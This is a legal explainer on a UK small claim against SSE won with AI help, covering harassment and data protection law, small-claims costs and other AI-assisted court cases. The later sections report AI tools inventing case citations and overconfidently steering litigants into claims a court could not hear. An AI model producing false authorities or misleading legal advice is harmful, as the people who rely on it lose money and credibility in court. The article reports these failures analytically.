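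The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in severe terms. The judges accepted that the bank had been sensible to write and telephone at first, but said that a debt "does not give the creditor the right to bombard the debtor" with calls. Once the debtor had made clear that she would not discuss the matter by telephone, the bank's proper course was to sue her. One judge added that the bank should change its systems rather than treat damages as a cost of doing business.

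The same reasoning applies to a disputed energy bill. If SSE believed that Hopkins owed it £1,091, it could have brought a claim and proved the debt. His position was better than Ms Roberts's in one respect, because she had exceeded her limits and he owed nothing. But she had received 547 calls. Her award was about £14 a call, although courts do not calculate damages that way.

Other harassment claims have failed. In *Calland v Financial Conduct Authority* (2015), a claim against the UK's financial regulator, the Court of Appeal accepted the claimant's full account and still found the case hopeless. Lord Justice Lewison said the regulator's conduct was nowhere near the threshold, "not even at the front garden gate". A litigant whose chatbot finds only Ferguson and Roberts would therefore get too optimistic a picture.

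### Why the credit-score claim failed

Hopkins asked for £250 for the effect of the dispute on his credit score. The judge dismissed this claim because it did not appear to be one the law recognises and because Hopkins had not proved any loss. Either reason would have been enough, so better evidence alone would not have changed the result.

A credit score is an estimate, usually by a credit reference agency, of how likely someone is to repay what they borrow. A lower score can cost a person money, but someone who doesn't apply for credit while their score is low may lose nothing. Part of Farley's claim against his surveyor had failed for a similar reason. He had hoped to recover a fall in the value of his house but could not show that he had overpaid for it.

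To claim for breach of contract, Hopkins would have needed to identify a term that SSE had broken, show that the breach had put false information on his credit file, and prove what this had cost him. Good evidence would have been a letter from a lender refusing a loan because of the SSE debt, or two loan offers, one from before the entry appeared and one from after. For example, if a lender had charged him two percentage points more on a £6,000 loan, he could have claimed about £120 for the first year.

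Courts sometimes award more for damage to a person's credit. In Durkin v DSG Retail (2014), a Scottish case, the Supreme Court upheld an award of £8,000 to a man after a lender wrongly reported him as being in default. But the lender had broken a duty of care towards him, and the courts had accepted that his credit had suffered.

Data protection law would probably have suited Hopkins better, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. Halliday brought such a claim against Creation Consumer Finance, from which he had bought a television on credit. After an earlier dispute, a court had ordered the company to delete its data about him. The company instead sent false information to the credit reference agency Equifax, whose records from February to September 2008 showed him owing £1,500.

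Halliday, who also represented himself, could not prove that this had harmed his credit. The Court of Appeal gave him £750 for distress, which happens to match Hopkins's award, and £1 in nominal damages, a token sum for a legal wrong without proven loss. Halliday had asked for much more, by analogy with discrimination cases, where the guidelines then allowed £6,000 to £18,000 for serious conduct. Lady Justice Arden did not find the comparison helpful. She treated the false entries as the result of one mistake and found no proof of malice.

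At that time, a claimant normally had to prove some other damage before a court could compensate distress, so the £1 mattered. The Data Protection Act 2018 removed any doubt by expressly including distress as damage a person can claim for. Hopkins could therefore have argued that SSE had sent a credit reference agency false information about him and that this had distressed him, even if no lender had turned him down. He would have needed a copy of his credit file showing the entry, evidence that it came from SSE, and a statement describing its effect on him.

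£250 would have been a modest request by Halliday's standard. But the judge would not have compensated the same distress twice, so Hopkins would have had to separate his worry about the false entry from his worry about the bills and debt collectors. Neither press report covers how he presented the claim or whether he mentioned data protection.

The law on small data protection claims may also change. The UK Supreme Court is considering an appeal unrelated to the surveyor case, which it summarises in *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026). A pension administrator posted the benefit statements of 432 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses, and the court has to decide whether distress must reach a minimum level of seriousness before a person can claim. In October 2026 the administrator argued that trivial breaches should not be compensated,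 according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. The court had not given judgment by 10 October. If the administrator wins, a claimant who is merely annoyed by a false entry may get nothing.

Libel was a less practical option. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) advises that an energy supplier can be liable for untrue statements that may damage a customer's reputation, which could include reporting a false debt to a credit agency. But a libel claimant must prove serious harm to their reputation and must normally sue within one year. The County Court generally cannot hear libel claims, so Hopkins could not have added one to his small claim.

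### What the recital can do

The judge did not award damages for harassment but included in the order a recital, an introductory passage that records something without requiring it. Under the recital, as Times Higher Education quotes it, debt collection by SSE or its agents, "should it continue, amounts to harassment". Without the reference to agents, SSE could have blamed a debt collection company.

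Three days after the judgment, by his own account, Hopkins received another demand. The recital contained no order, so he could not have asked the court to punish SSE for disobeying it. An injunction would have been much stronger, because breaching an injunction against harassment without a reasonable excuse is a crime under the Protection from Harassment Act, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can fine it.

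The recital is most useful as evidence of what SSE knew. A claimant has to show that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that its conduct amounted to harassment. Once SSE received the order, it had a judge's written opinion on that question. It would then find it very hard to argue in another court that a reasonable company in its position would have seen nothing wrong with sending more demands.

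However, a later judge would have to examine what SSE did after the order. The press reports mention only one demand after the judgment, and one letter is not a course of conduct. If a computer sent it before anyone entered the judgment in SSE's records, a judge might regard it as a mistake, although Lord Justice Jacob's comments suggest that this excuse would weaken with each further letter.

If more demands arrived, Hopkins could send SSE and its collectors a copy of the order and warn them that he would sue for harassment. If he sued, he could seek damages and an injunction. The Act also covers an "apprehended" breach, so he could sue before the new demands amounted to harassment. Unlike the declaration and the recital, an injunction requiring SSE to stop the letters would be enforceable.

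The authorities could also prosecute, since harassing a debtor is a separate offence under the Administration of Justice Act 1970 (Gold, 2009, *All that gas*). In Ferguson's case, Lord Justice Sedley said that individuals should not have to risk their savings and homes by suing, and that local public bodies should bring companies before the magistrates. A council's trading standards department could do this, but a single customer cannot make it prosecute.

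### Whether £5,000 was realistic

Hopkins told Rose that a claim for around £5,000, including harassment but not the credit claim, would have been closer to the case law that Claude Fable found. He did not name the cases, so they can't be checked, but the best-known cases in this area give his figure some support.

| Case | What the company did | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson v British Gas (2009) | Sent bills and threats for about five months to a former customer | £10,000 claimed, including £5,000 for distress; settled for an undisclosed sum |
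| Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013) | Made 547 calls over small overdraft excesses | £7,500 for harassment |
| Halliday v Creation (2013) | Sent false information about a £1,500 debt to a credit agency | £750 for distress and £1 in nominal damages |
| Hopkins v SSE (2026) | Billed a household for a dead meter and sent debt collectors after the ombudsman's decision | £750 for distress and inconvenience |

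Hopkins could reasonably have claimed £5,000 if he could show persistent and threatening demands. That is what Ferguson claimed for distress alone and two-thirds of what Ms Roberts won. Under the Harassment Act, he could also have claimed any financial loss that the harassment had caused, possibly including a proven loss from the damage to his credit. The recital is the best evidence that Judge Walker would have taken such a claim seriously, because it shows that the judge was willing to call this debt collection harassment if it continued. But that condition may mean the judge thought SSE's conduct did not yet amount to harassment.

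Hopkins would have found it harder to win £5,000 than to claim it. Ferguson's figure was only the amount she claimed, and Ms Roberts had received several hundred calls after asking the bank to stop. The judge's remark that Hopkins could have had more than £750 is encouraging, but neither report gives a figure, and the judge may have had only £1,000 in mind. The remark also seems to have been about the claim Hopkins actually made, so it does not show what the judge would have awarded for harassment.

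Fable's apparent advice on the credit claim was sound, since Hopkins lost that claim for reasons a search of the case law could have revealed. A careful lawyer might also have suggested rewriting it as a data protection claim, if Hopkins had evidence of a false entry. It is unknown whether Fable suggested this.

By the time Hopkins had the model's research, he would have needed SSE's agreement or the court's permission to change the claim. In deciding whether to allow the change, a judge would consider how late the request was, whether the other side had time to answer the new allegations, and whether the parties would lose their hearing date. To add harassment, Hopkins would have needed evidence about every letter and call and their effect on him. SSE could fairly have asked for time to reply, while its debt collectors remained active. The new claim might also have taken the case outside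 the simplified small claims procedure.

He also could not simply have put the new case in his skeleton argument. A Court of Appeal decision in August 2026 illustrates the risk. *UK court dismisses appeal in data protection rights infringement suit* (So, 2026) reports that people suing the law firm DWF for breaches of data protection law had changed their claims without applying for permission to amend. The court refused to let them reopen a ruling that had cleared the firm, as *Court of Appeal upholds data breach ruling in favour of law firm* (Rose, 2026) also reports.

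Hopkins would have had a better chance with a smaller amendment that kept the same facts and legal basis and only raised the amount for distress, perhaps to £1,500 or £2,000. SSE would have needed little or no new evidence to respond, and the judge's remark suggests that at least part of the increase would have succeeded. He can't now bring a second claim for the same distress, because courts don't normally let people sue again for something they could have claimed the first time. A new claim would have to concern what SSE did after the judgment.

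## What the case cost and what it paid

SSE had to pay Hopkins £1,087.88, made up of £750 in damages and £337.88 in interest and costs. The declaration also freed him from the £1,091 demand, so he was £2,178.88 better off. That was little money for the hours he says he spent on the dispute.

### The return per hour

Part of the £337.88 reimbursed Hopkins for court fees. A claimant pays one fee to start a money claim and another for the hearing, and both rise with the amount claimed, including interest. Hopkins apparently asked for £750 for distress and £250 for his credit score, so with interest his claim came to slightly more than £1,000. The fee for starting a claim of that size was £80 in August 2026, according to the government guide *Make a court claim for money*. The hearing fee was £123, according to the law firm Boyes Turner's *Court fees as of 8th April 2025*.

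Together these fees come to £203. The remaining £134.88 would be about two and a quarter years' interest on £750 at 8%, the rate claimants usually ask for, so the estimate is plausible. But Hopkins may have paid more, because the court can charge separately for a non-money claim, such as one for a declaration. He may also have paid less, because people on low incomes can apply for help with fees. The hearing fee may since have changed. The Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees* announced fee changes for 13 July 2026, a week before his hearing, but he would normally have paid by then.

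Hopkins told Times Higher Education that contesting the debt had taken "at the very least a hundred hours" and that the whole ordeal had "consumed hundreds of hours". Both are rough recollections. The second could mean anything from 200 hours upwards, and the table uses 300.

| What is counted | Amount | Per hour, 100 hours | Per hour, 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE's payment and the cancelled demand | £2,178.88 | £21.79 | £7.26 |
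| The same, less estimated court fees | £1,975.88 | £19.76 | £6.59 |
| SSE's payment alone, less estimated court fees | £884.88 | £8.85 | £2.95 |

The minimum wage for adults was £12.71 an hour at the time of the hearing. Even if the cancelled demand is counted in full, Hopkins earned less than that per hour once he had spent more than about 155 hours on the dispute. As a part-time software engineer, he could almost certainly have made more money by working.

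Whether the £1,091 should count as a gain is debatable. Hopkins had never owed the money and had refused to pay it, so the declaration brought him no money. But many people in his position would eventually have paid to stop the debt collectors, and compared with them he was £1,091 better off. Even paying might not have ended the matter, because SSE could have kept billing him while the old account stayed open.

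### What the winner of a small claim gets back

In most civil cases, the loser pays a large part of the winner's legal costs. In small claims, rule 27.14 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* prevents the court from ordering this, with a few exceptions. The winner can recover the court fees, a small fixed sum for starting the claim, and the reasonable cost of travelling to the hearing. Limited amounts are also recoverable for an expert's fees and for earnings lost by attending the hearing.

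A party can claim up to £95 a day in lost earnings, but only for the hearing and any nights away from home. Hopkins could not normally claim anything for the evenings and weekends he spent on his bundle, even though that time was most of what he put into the case.

The list leaves out almost all lawyers' fees. The housing charity Shelter's guide *Legal costs in small claims track fast track and multi track* explains that the procedure is meant to let individuals bring a case without a solicitor. The rule also protected Hopkins, because SSE could not normally have made him pay for its barrister if he had lost.

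But the rule makes it uneconomic to hire a lawyer for a claim of this size. In a Court of Appeal judgment from July 2026, *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) describes a man who was suing his bank for about £2,750 over hidden commission on an insurance policy. He dropped the claim twelve days before the hearing. His own solicitors explained that a barrister's fee would have used up essentially all of the money, even if he won. They gave no exact fee, but their explanation suggests that representation at the hearing alone could have cost more than SSE had to pay Hopkins.

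Preparation would have cost extra. If a junior solicitor charged £200 an hour, ten hours would come to £2,400 with VAT. Even counting the cancelled bill, Hopkins would have won and still been about £400 worse off. Some services are cheaper. PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* reports that a regulated AI law firm charged another claimant about $500 on a £7,000 claim.

Hopkins would also have risked more in court fees if he had claimed the £5,000 he later had in mind. Interest would have pushed the claim above £5,000, and on the same fee lists he would have paid £455 to start it and £346 for the hearing. If the claim had failed, he would have lost all £801, about four times the fees he probably paid.

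The main exception to the costs rule is that the judge can order a party who behaves unreasonably to pay further costs, which could include something for the time of a litigant in person. Hopkins had some grounds to ask for this, because SSE had served evidence late and, by his account, wrongly denied receiving his letter before action. Neither press report mentions such a request, and £337.88 is too little to include much for his time.

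### The settlement he refused

Hopkins told Rose that SSE had offered to settle before the hearing for more than the court later awarded. Hopkins refused because the offer came with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, and he wanted what had happened to be public.

The size of the offer isn't known. "More than the court awarded" could mean more than the £750 in damages or more than the full £1,087.88, and it is unclear whether SSE offered to cancel the £1,091. SSE was going to pay a barrister whose fee it could not recover, so settling for more than the claim was worth might still have been cheaper than winning.

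In a larger case, refusing the offer could have cost Hopkins a lot of money. A claimant who rejects a formal offer and then wins less must usually pay the defendant's legal costs from the date the offer expired. That scheme does not apply to small claims. Under rule 27.14, rejecting an offer does not by itself count as unreasonable behaviour, though a judge can consider it with other factors.

The Court of Appeal has interpreted the rule in favour of litigants. In Dammermann v Lanyon Bowdler (2017), it held that a party had not behaved unreasonably merely by refusing an offer that turned out to be fairly generous. The test is whether the conduct "permits of a reasonable explanation". The court also said, as Cockerill recounts, that fear of paying costs should not too easily deter people from bringing small claims. Hopkins's wish to speak freely about a company that had wrongly pursued him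 was surely a reasonable explanation.

Some companies' lawyers threaten claimants with costs anyway. Barclays' solicitors repeatedly told the claimant in Orton that his case had no real prospect of success and that he would face costs if he continued. He offered to settle for £3,250 and gradually lowered his offer to £1,690, but the bank would agree only to let him drop the claim without paying its costs. He dropped it after the bank's deadline, and a district judge ordered him to pay. A circuit judge upheld the order, but the Court of Appeal set it aside, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Cockerill noted that the bank's early letters had relied on costs rules that do not apply to small claims. A litigant who gets such a letter can check this by reading one page of the rules.

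By refusing SSE's offer, Hopkins risked losing the case. He would then have received no compensation, lost his court fees and still faced the demand for £1,091. He won but received less than SSE had offered.

In return, Hopkins got a public finding that he was right, the judge's warning to SSE about harassment, and the freedom to describe the case to reporters and donors. But a settlement could have bound SSE by contract to close the old account, correct his credit file and call off its debt collectors, none of which the declaration required. It isn't known whether SSE offered any such terms. Hopkins says a new demand arrived three days after the judgment, which suggests they would have been worth having.

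### Recovering the cost of an AI subscription

Four months after Hopkins won, the High Court let two other litigants in person recover the cost of the AI tool they had used. Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, both in their seventies, rented a flat from Wargrave on Thames Housing Association. According to Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*, they had stopped using their underfloor heating, which they thought was unsafe, and stopped paying their electricity charge. The association said the charge also covered electricity for the communal areas, and went to court for possession of the flat. A judge found the tenants in breach of their agreement and made a suspended possession order, which let them stay as long as they kept to its conditions.

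The tenants appealed, and Mr Justice Sweeting ruled that the electricity charge did not cover the communal areas. They could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer. Lee (2026) explains in *AI and Legal Costs* that they borrowed money from Hitchens's brother and paid £124 a month for a year, £1,488 in all, for an AI service with a specialist legal agent. They used it to find authorities, research the law and prepare their arguments.

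The association accepted that it owed the tenants costs but objected to paying for the subscription. It argued that the subscription was an overhead, part of the general cost of running a case, and that allowing it would affect many other cases involving litigants in person. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that no earlier decision directly covered the point.

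The judge did not accept that the tenants had paid for legal services, because they had done the legal work themselves. He then asked whether the subscription was a disbursement, meaning a specific expense of the case, and whether it was reasonable and proportionate. Courts already apply that test to other technology, such as platforms for sharing documents. He thought it would be odd if lawyers could use AI in a case but people without lawyers in effect could not, and he allowed the full £1,488. But he substantially reduced the tenants' claim for their own time.

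The judge stressed that other litigants would not automatically recover such costs. This appeal was mainly about a point of law, and the tenants had a lot to lose. They had bought the subscription specifically for the case, and their arguments were careful and successful. He also noted that they "did not use a general or free LLM" (large language model).

The ruling would probably not have helped Hopkins. Rule 27.14 limits the costs that the winner of a small claim can recover, and these do not include AI subscriptions. A judge could award the cost of one only after finding that the other side had behaved unreasonably. Hopkins also used general chatbots, and he may have been paying for them anyway.

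The tenants' tool would have been a bad buy for Hopkins's claim. Nine months at £124 a month would have cost £1,116, slightly more than everything SSE had to pay him. The ruling is more useful to people with larger cases, or with housing cases like the tenants', where a winner can recover ordinary legal costs.

### What the AI saved

AI saved Hopkins time, especially in answering SSE's late evidence. It did not save him a lawyer's fee in the usual sense, because he could not have paid one. Without AI, he would have had to prepare the case by hand or give it up.

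Nobody knows how much time AI saved Hopkins. He says he spent at least a hundred hours with its help, but he has not estimated how long the work would have taken without it. Courts have been cautious about assuming such savings when assessing lawyers' bills. Lee reports that in October 2026 a US federal appeals court rejected an argument that the winning side's lawyers should have billed fewer hours because they had used AI, as the losing side had no evidence for it. Earlier that year, the Patents Court in England refused for similar reasons to cut a defendant's budget for disclosing documents.

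AI was little help with much of the work. Hopkins had to complain to SSE and the ombudsman, find his old bills and emails, check what the chatbots wrote, pay the court fees and spend a day at the hearing. AI also did not help with the debt collectors while he waited. He told Times Higher Education that the case took much of his time and energy even with AI.

### The cost to his doctorate

Hopkins was due to finish his doctorate in October 2026, but it has been extended. He said that his performance dropped "all over" during the dispute, because he was trying to do difficult research while worrying that debt collectors might turn up. A hundred hours is less than three weeks of full-time work, and 300 is about eight. The worry may well have harmed him more than the paperwork did, but there is no good way to measure that.

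Times Higher Education does not report how long the extension is or how much of it the dispute caused. Hopkins started in 2020, during the pandemic, and had a part-time job, so SSE may not be responsible for the whole delay.

On a friend's advice, he started a GoFundMe campaign to cover his living costs while he finishes and to let him take up opportunities he had missed. The UK's national research funder set a minimum stipend of £20,780 a year for doctoral students in 2025–26. At that rate, SSE's payment of £1,087.88 would support a student for about 19 days.

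## Other people who used AI in court

Hopkins is one of several people whose use of AI in a legal dispute made the news in 2025 and 2026. Most of the winners took small, narrow disputes to courts or tribunals set up for people without lawyers. Most of the losers whose cases attracted comment had brought larger claims under stricter rules, and some of those claims would probably have failed no matter who drafted them.

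### The £7,000 claim and Garfield AI

Two months before Hopkins's hearing, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court. She used Garfield AI, a law firm that recovers debts of up to £10,000. According to the London law firm Slaughter and May, the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield in May 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. Customers upload their invoices and contracts. The software then writes the letters and court documents and guides customers through each stage.

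In Taquidir's case, the software generated the letter before action, prepared the claim, and answered the defence and a counterclaim (a claim the defendant makes in return). It also drafted four witness statements and prepared the bundle. Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case.

The hearing lasted three hours, with several witnesses and a lot of cross-examination, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). The judge took time to consider the decision, then awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim, as Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports. Li said the case depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement, and on what terms. Documents alone could not settle that, so the barrister's questioning probably mattered more than it would have in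 Hopkins's case, where SSE's emails contradicted its defence.

*Garfield AI's first court victory*, a commentary by another law firm, Foot Anstey, gives a reported fee of £400 for the early letters and starting the claim. It is not clear whether this also covered the later work or the barrister. The winner of a small claim cannot normally recover a barrister's fee.

Some headlines credited the victory to the AI. Alex Cook, senior partner at the law firm Helix Law, objected that no chatbot had won a case. He pointed out that a solicitor, Philip Young, is responsible for all of Garfield's work and that a barrister appeared in court. Cook also argued that ordinary templates and mail merges could do much the same at this level.

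He is right about who was responsible. His point about templates is weaker, because a template can produce a demand for payment but not a reply to a particular counterclaim or the accounts of four witnesses. But nobody has published the software's drafts, so outsiders can't tell how much Young or Li had to correct.

Garfield describes the case more modestly than the headlines did. The firm calls it the first trial victory "with the support of a regulated AI lawyer", and Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". Young, who founded the firm, says the judge must have known about the AI because it was obvious from the court papers, though the judge did not comment on it. The judgment is unreported, so most of the public information comes from the winning side, as it does in Hopkins's case.

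Taquidir had more help than Hopkins. A regulated firm was responsible for her documents, and she did not have to question witnesses herself. Her case is better evidence than his that AI can make a legal service cheap, but weaker evidence of what someone can achieve without one.

### A rent rise, a parking charge and a university job

A tenant in south London, called David in press reports, challenged a rent rise of £17.92 a month on his one-bedroom flat. According to *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026), he looked up similar flats on the property website Zoopla, then used an AI model to draft his case, check his work and put the evidence together. The tribunal decided he had already been paying too much and cut his rent by about $279 (roughly £210) a month, or about £2,500 a year.

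He had little to lose. Since 1 May 2026 an application to the rent tribunal has cost £47, and a landlord cannot evict a tenant for making one, according to Shelter's *Rent increases for private tenants*. The tribunal can also no longer set a rent higher than the landlord proposed, as Property118's *Rent increase challenge rules spark court backlog fears* (2026) explains.

The tribunal looks at what both sides send in and at other rents in the area, so David's comparisons probably mattered more than the wording of his application. A tenant could make the same comparisons without AI. Wilkins does not name the model or say whether David spoke at a hearing.

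Rafal Gorfal, a driver from Essex, used ChatGPT to contest a £100 parking charge from August 2023. He had queued for a payment machine in Newquay, found that it took only cash, and lost more time downloading an app to pay by phone. According to TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’*, he showed the chatbot the debt collectors' letters, and it advised him on his replies and next steps. The other side dropped the charge a few weeks before he was due in court.

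No judge decided that Gorfal was right, and the other side may have given up for its own reasons. Sending a lawyer to a hearing over a £100 claim can easily cost a company more than it could win. But the chatbot may still have helped him respond properly. A defendant who ignores a county court claim can lose without a hearing, even if he has a good defence.

The case most like Hopkins's comes from Australia. Gregory Baker, who taught computing at Macquarie University on a casual contract, asked to become a permanent part-time employee. The university refused, and in December 2025 he took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. He represented himself and won in 2026.

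According to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*, Baker learned from an AI tool that he might be entitled to convert his job. He then used several paid AI agents, including ChatGPT Pro, to assemble the case, follow up references and predict the university's arguments. Like Hopkins, he worked with computers for a living. He also seems to have limited his argument to his teaching in one unit, whereas less expert users often include every possible complaint in a claim, even ones that make no sense.

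Two English tenants in their seventies also won a High Court appeal using a specialist AI tool, and the judge let them recover the cost of their subscription.

### Claims that failed

In July 2026, solicitors for the insurer NFU Mutual described an injury claim against an employer by someone who had relied heavily on Grapple Law, an AI service that helps users write legal letters. *AI in the dock* (Laight and Laver, 2026) lists many errors. The claimant had disregarded the time limit for suing (normally three years for an injury) and left out important facts. The claimant had also supplied no medical evidence or list of losses, and had skipped the steps required before a claim.

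The use of AI was easy to recognise because the court documents still contained the tool's prompts to the claimant. The County Court struck out the claim and ordered the claimant to pay £3,500 in costs. People who lose an injury claim do not normally have to pay the defendant's costs, but they may have to if a court strikes the claim out.

In another County Court case, a claimant let a chatbot draft claims against a former employer for unfair dismissal, defamation and breaches of the rules that protect staff when a business changes hands. The County Court has no power to decide any of these. The claimant added a claim for breach of contract worth £297,500, which the court could have heard, but did not say which terms the employer had broken. The employer's solicitors challenged the court's jurisdiction, and the court struck out all the claims. The claimant lost about £20,000 in total, made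 up of the £10,000 fee for starting the case and some of the employer's costs.

Solicitors for the winning side wrote both accounts to advertise their services, and they had a reason to blame AI. Neither account names the claimant or links to a judgment. The errors they describe are specific and plausible, but it is harder to know how much of the harm AI caused. An injury claim brought too late may fail even if an expert drafts it. The choice of court is a better example of harm from AI, since correct advice on that point could have saved the claimant most of the money.

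Taiwo v Homelets of Bath, which reached the High Court in late 2025, involved false authorities. The claimant had sought about £2 million over harassment and assault connected with her tenancy. A judge dismissed the claim after finding that she had been fundamentally dishonest about it. She then asked for permission to appeal. Her litigation friend, a person who conducts a case for someone who cannot do so themselves, was not a lawyer.

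A skeleton argument filed for Taiwo in March 2025 cited a Court of Appeal decision, Irani v Duchy Farm Kennels. According to the law firm CMS's analysis, *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the court asked for a copy before the hearing in November, and nobody could produce one. The judge concluded that AI had invented the case. An earlier skeleton argument had cited an appeal in Chapman v Tameside Hospital. A 2016 county court case had that name, but there was no appeal, and the judge found that Google's AI Overview could produce the same false reference.

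The High Court refused permission to appeal and ordered the claimant to pay 75% of the other side's reasonable costs from the date when a judge had first refused permission on paper. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* explains that this was harsh because the other side does not have to take part at this stage of an appeal, so it usually gets none of its costs. The court also made a civil restraint order against the claimant and her litigation friend, which limits further applications without a judge's permission. It did so mainly because they had persistently made hopeless applications, and the false citations made matters worse.

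Long documents can also harm a case, even if every citation is real. One claimant, known as CX, sent a tribunal four documents totalling 47 pages, asking it to reconsider its compensation decision. According to the Law Gazette, the judge thought AI had written them and found them long, repetitive and in places hard to understand. She said tribunals find it easier if people make their points in a single document in their own words. The skeleton argument written with ChatGPT that Lee discussed in September 2026 was even longer, at 300 pages.

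### The cases compared

| Case | At stake | Court or tribunal | AI tool | Checking | Who argued it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | £1,091 bill and £1,000 claimed | County Court | ChatGPT and Claude | Apparently his own | Hopkins | Won nearly everything |
| Taquidir | £7,000 | County Court | Garfield AI | Regulated firm | Barrister | Won in full |
| David | £17.92 a month | Rent tribunal | Not reported | Compared local rents; used AI to check his work | Not reported | Rent cut by about £210 a month |
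| Gorfal | £100 | No hearing | ChatGPT | Not reported | Nobody | Charge dropped |
| Baker | Permanent part-time job | Fair Work Commission, Australia | ChatGPT Pro and other agents | Used AI to follow up references | Baker | Won |
| Injury claim | Not reported | County Court | Grapple Law | Not reported | Claimant had no lawyer | Struck out; £3,500 costs |
| Employment claim | £297,500 and other claims | County Court | Unnamed chatbot | Not reported | Claimant had no lawyer | Struck out; about £20,000 lost |
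| Taiwo | About £2 million | High Court | Not established | False cases not caught | Litigation friend | Appeal refused; 75% of costs; restraint order |

The winners' disputes were mostly simple to describe. David had to show what similar flats cost, and Hopkins had to show that SSE was billing him for a dead meter. The evidence already existed, and the AI helped them find and arrange it. The employment claimant asked the chatbot to decide what legal claims arose from losing a job and where to bring them, which is much harder. Hopkins lost his credit-score claim on a similar question.

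Using a tool made for legal work was not enough. Garfield and Grapple Law both market themselves as legal services, but a solicitor is responsible for Garfield's documents, and Garfield hired a barrister when the case reached trial. Grapple Law's user seems to have relied on a letter-writing service for a formal claim, which has much stricter rules about content.

The small claims rules also largely protected Hopkins from paying SSE's legal costs. The claimants whose claims failed either never had this protection or lost it. A person who relies on an overconfident chatbot to bring a weak claim can therefore lose far more money outside the small claims track.

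Better checking probably helped the winners, but the table is only weak evidence of this. Reporters rarely describe how people checked a chatbot's work, and most of what they do report comes from the winner. The strength of each person's claim explains the results at least as well. Taiwo, for example, lost because a judge found her dishonest, and checking the two false citations would not have changed that.

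### The penalties for citing false cases

The leading English decision on false citations, Ayinde v Haringey (6 June 2025), concerns lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that a claimant's lawyers had relied on five cases that did not exist, and that the High Court considered whether to start contempt proceedings against them. The court also set out what it expects from lawyers who use AI.

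Lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before they use it. The duty also covers research by someone else, so a solicitor can't blame a trainee. If a lawyer cites a false case, the court can criticise them publicly, make them pay the wasted costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or go to the police. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough, and the court will probably refer the lawyer to the regulator.

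In *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Judge Grimshaw (2026) applied these rules to a small claim about the return of goods. The claimant had lost and appealed through solicitors. Their documents cited real cases with the wrong references or for points those cases did not decide. One document also contained the note "your client was a litigant in person", which reads like a chatbot's advice to a lawyer. The other side's barrister spotted the faulty citations. The solicitor in charge admitted that he had not checked the research and that a paralegal might have used AI.

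Grimshaw did not start contempt proceedings, because contempt requires a person to know that the material is false or to have no honest belief that it is true, not just to be careless. He referred two solicitors to their regulator and had the judgment published. The claimant still won part of her appeal, after a barrister wrote a new skeleton argument without the bad citations.

A litigant in person owes no professional duties and has no regulator to whom a court could refer him. But the judge in Taiwo said that false citations are "just as unsatisfactory" when they come from a litigant in person or a litigation friend, although the penalty may differ. The court can still criticise him, order him to pay costs, strike out his case or limit his future applications. It can also punish him for contempt if he knew a citation was false. He is not in contempt if he honestly believed a chatbot, but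 that is harder to claim after the other side has said that it cannot find the cited case.

On the small claims track, a false citation would lead to a costs order only if the judge considered the litigant's behaviour unreasonable. A first mistake, promptly withdrawn, might not count as unreasonable, but repeating it after a warning probably would. Losing the judge's trust may matter more, because it can affect how the judge views the rest of the litigant's evidence.

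A court can be much more lenient with a person who has no lawyer than the other side wants, as a recent American case shows. Oscar Brownfield, who was representing himself against his employer in Oklahoma, cited fictitious cases in an AI-assisted request for sanctions against the employer's lawyers. The lawyers noticed and asked for $7,000 for the time they had spent on it. The judge fined him $500 and warned him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). In American cases where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 by October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. That figure includes payments towards the other side's costs as well as fines.

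### Counting false citations

By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). That was 736 more than on 9 June. But the number of new cases has fallen through the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

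The fall may shrink as he finds more decisions, since he can take weeks or months to learn of a ruling. Courts may also be writing less about the problem now that it is familiar. But better models are a plausible cause, particularly as more of them now search for a case before citing it.

The barrister Matthew Lee is less optimistic about the UK. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three. He expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but his list reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. Lee's count can rise while Charlotin's quarterly figures fall, because Lee's is a running total.

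Most of the people in both collections had no lawyer. Litigants in person account for 64% of Lee's entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. In the American part of Charlotin's database, Vaquill AI counted 885 cases by people representing themselves out of 1,492, or about 59%. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group has filed, so these counts can't be used to work out whether people without lawyers make mistakes more often than lawyers do.

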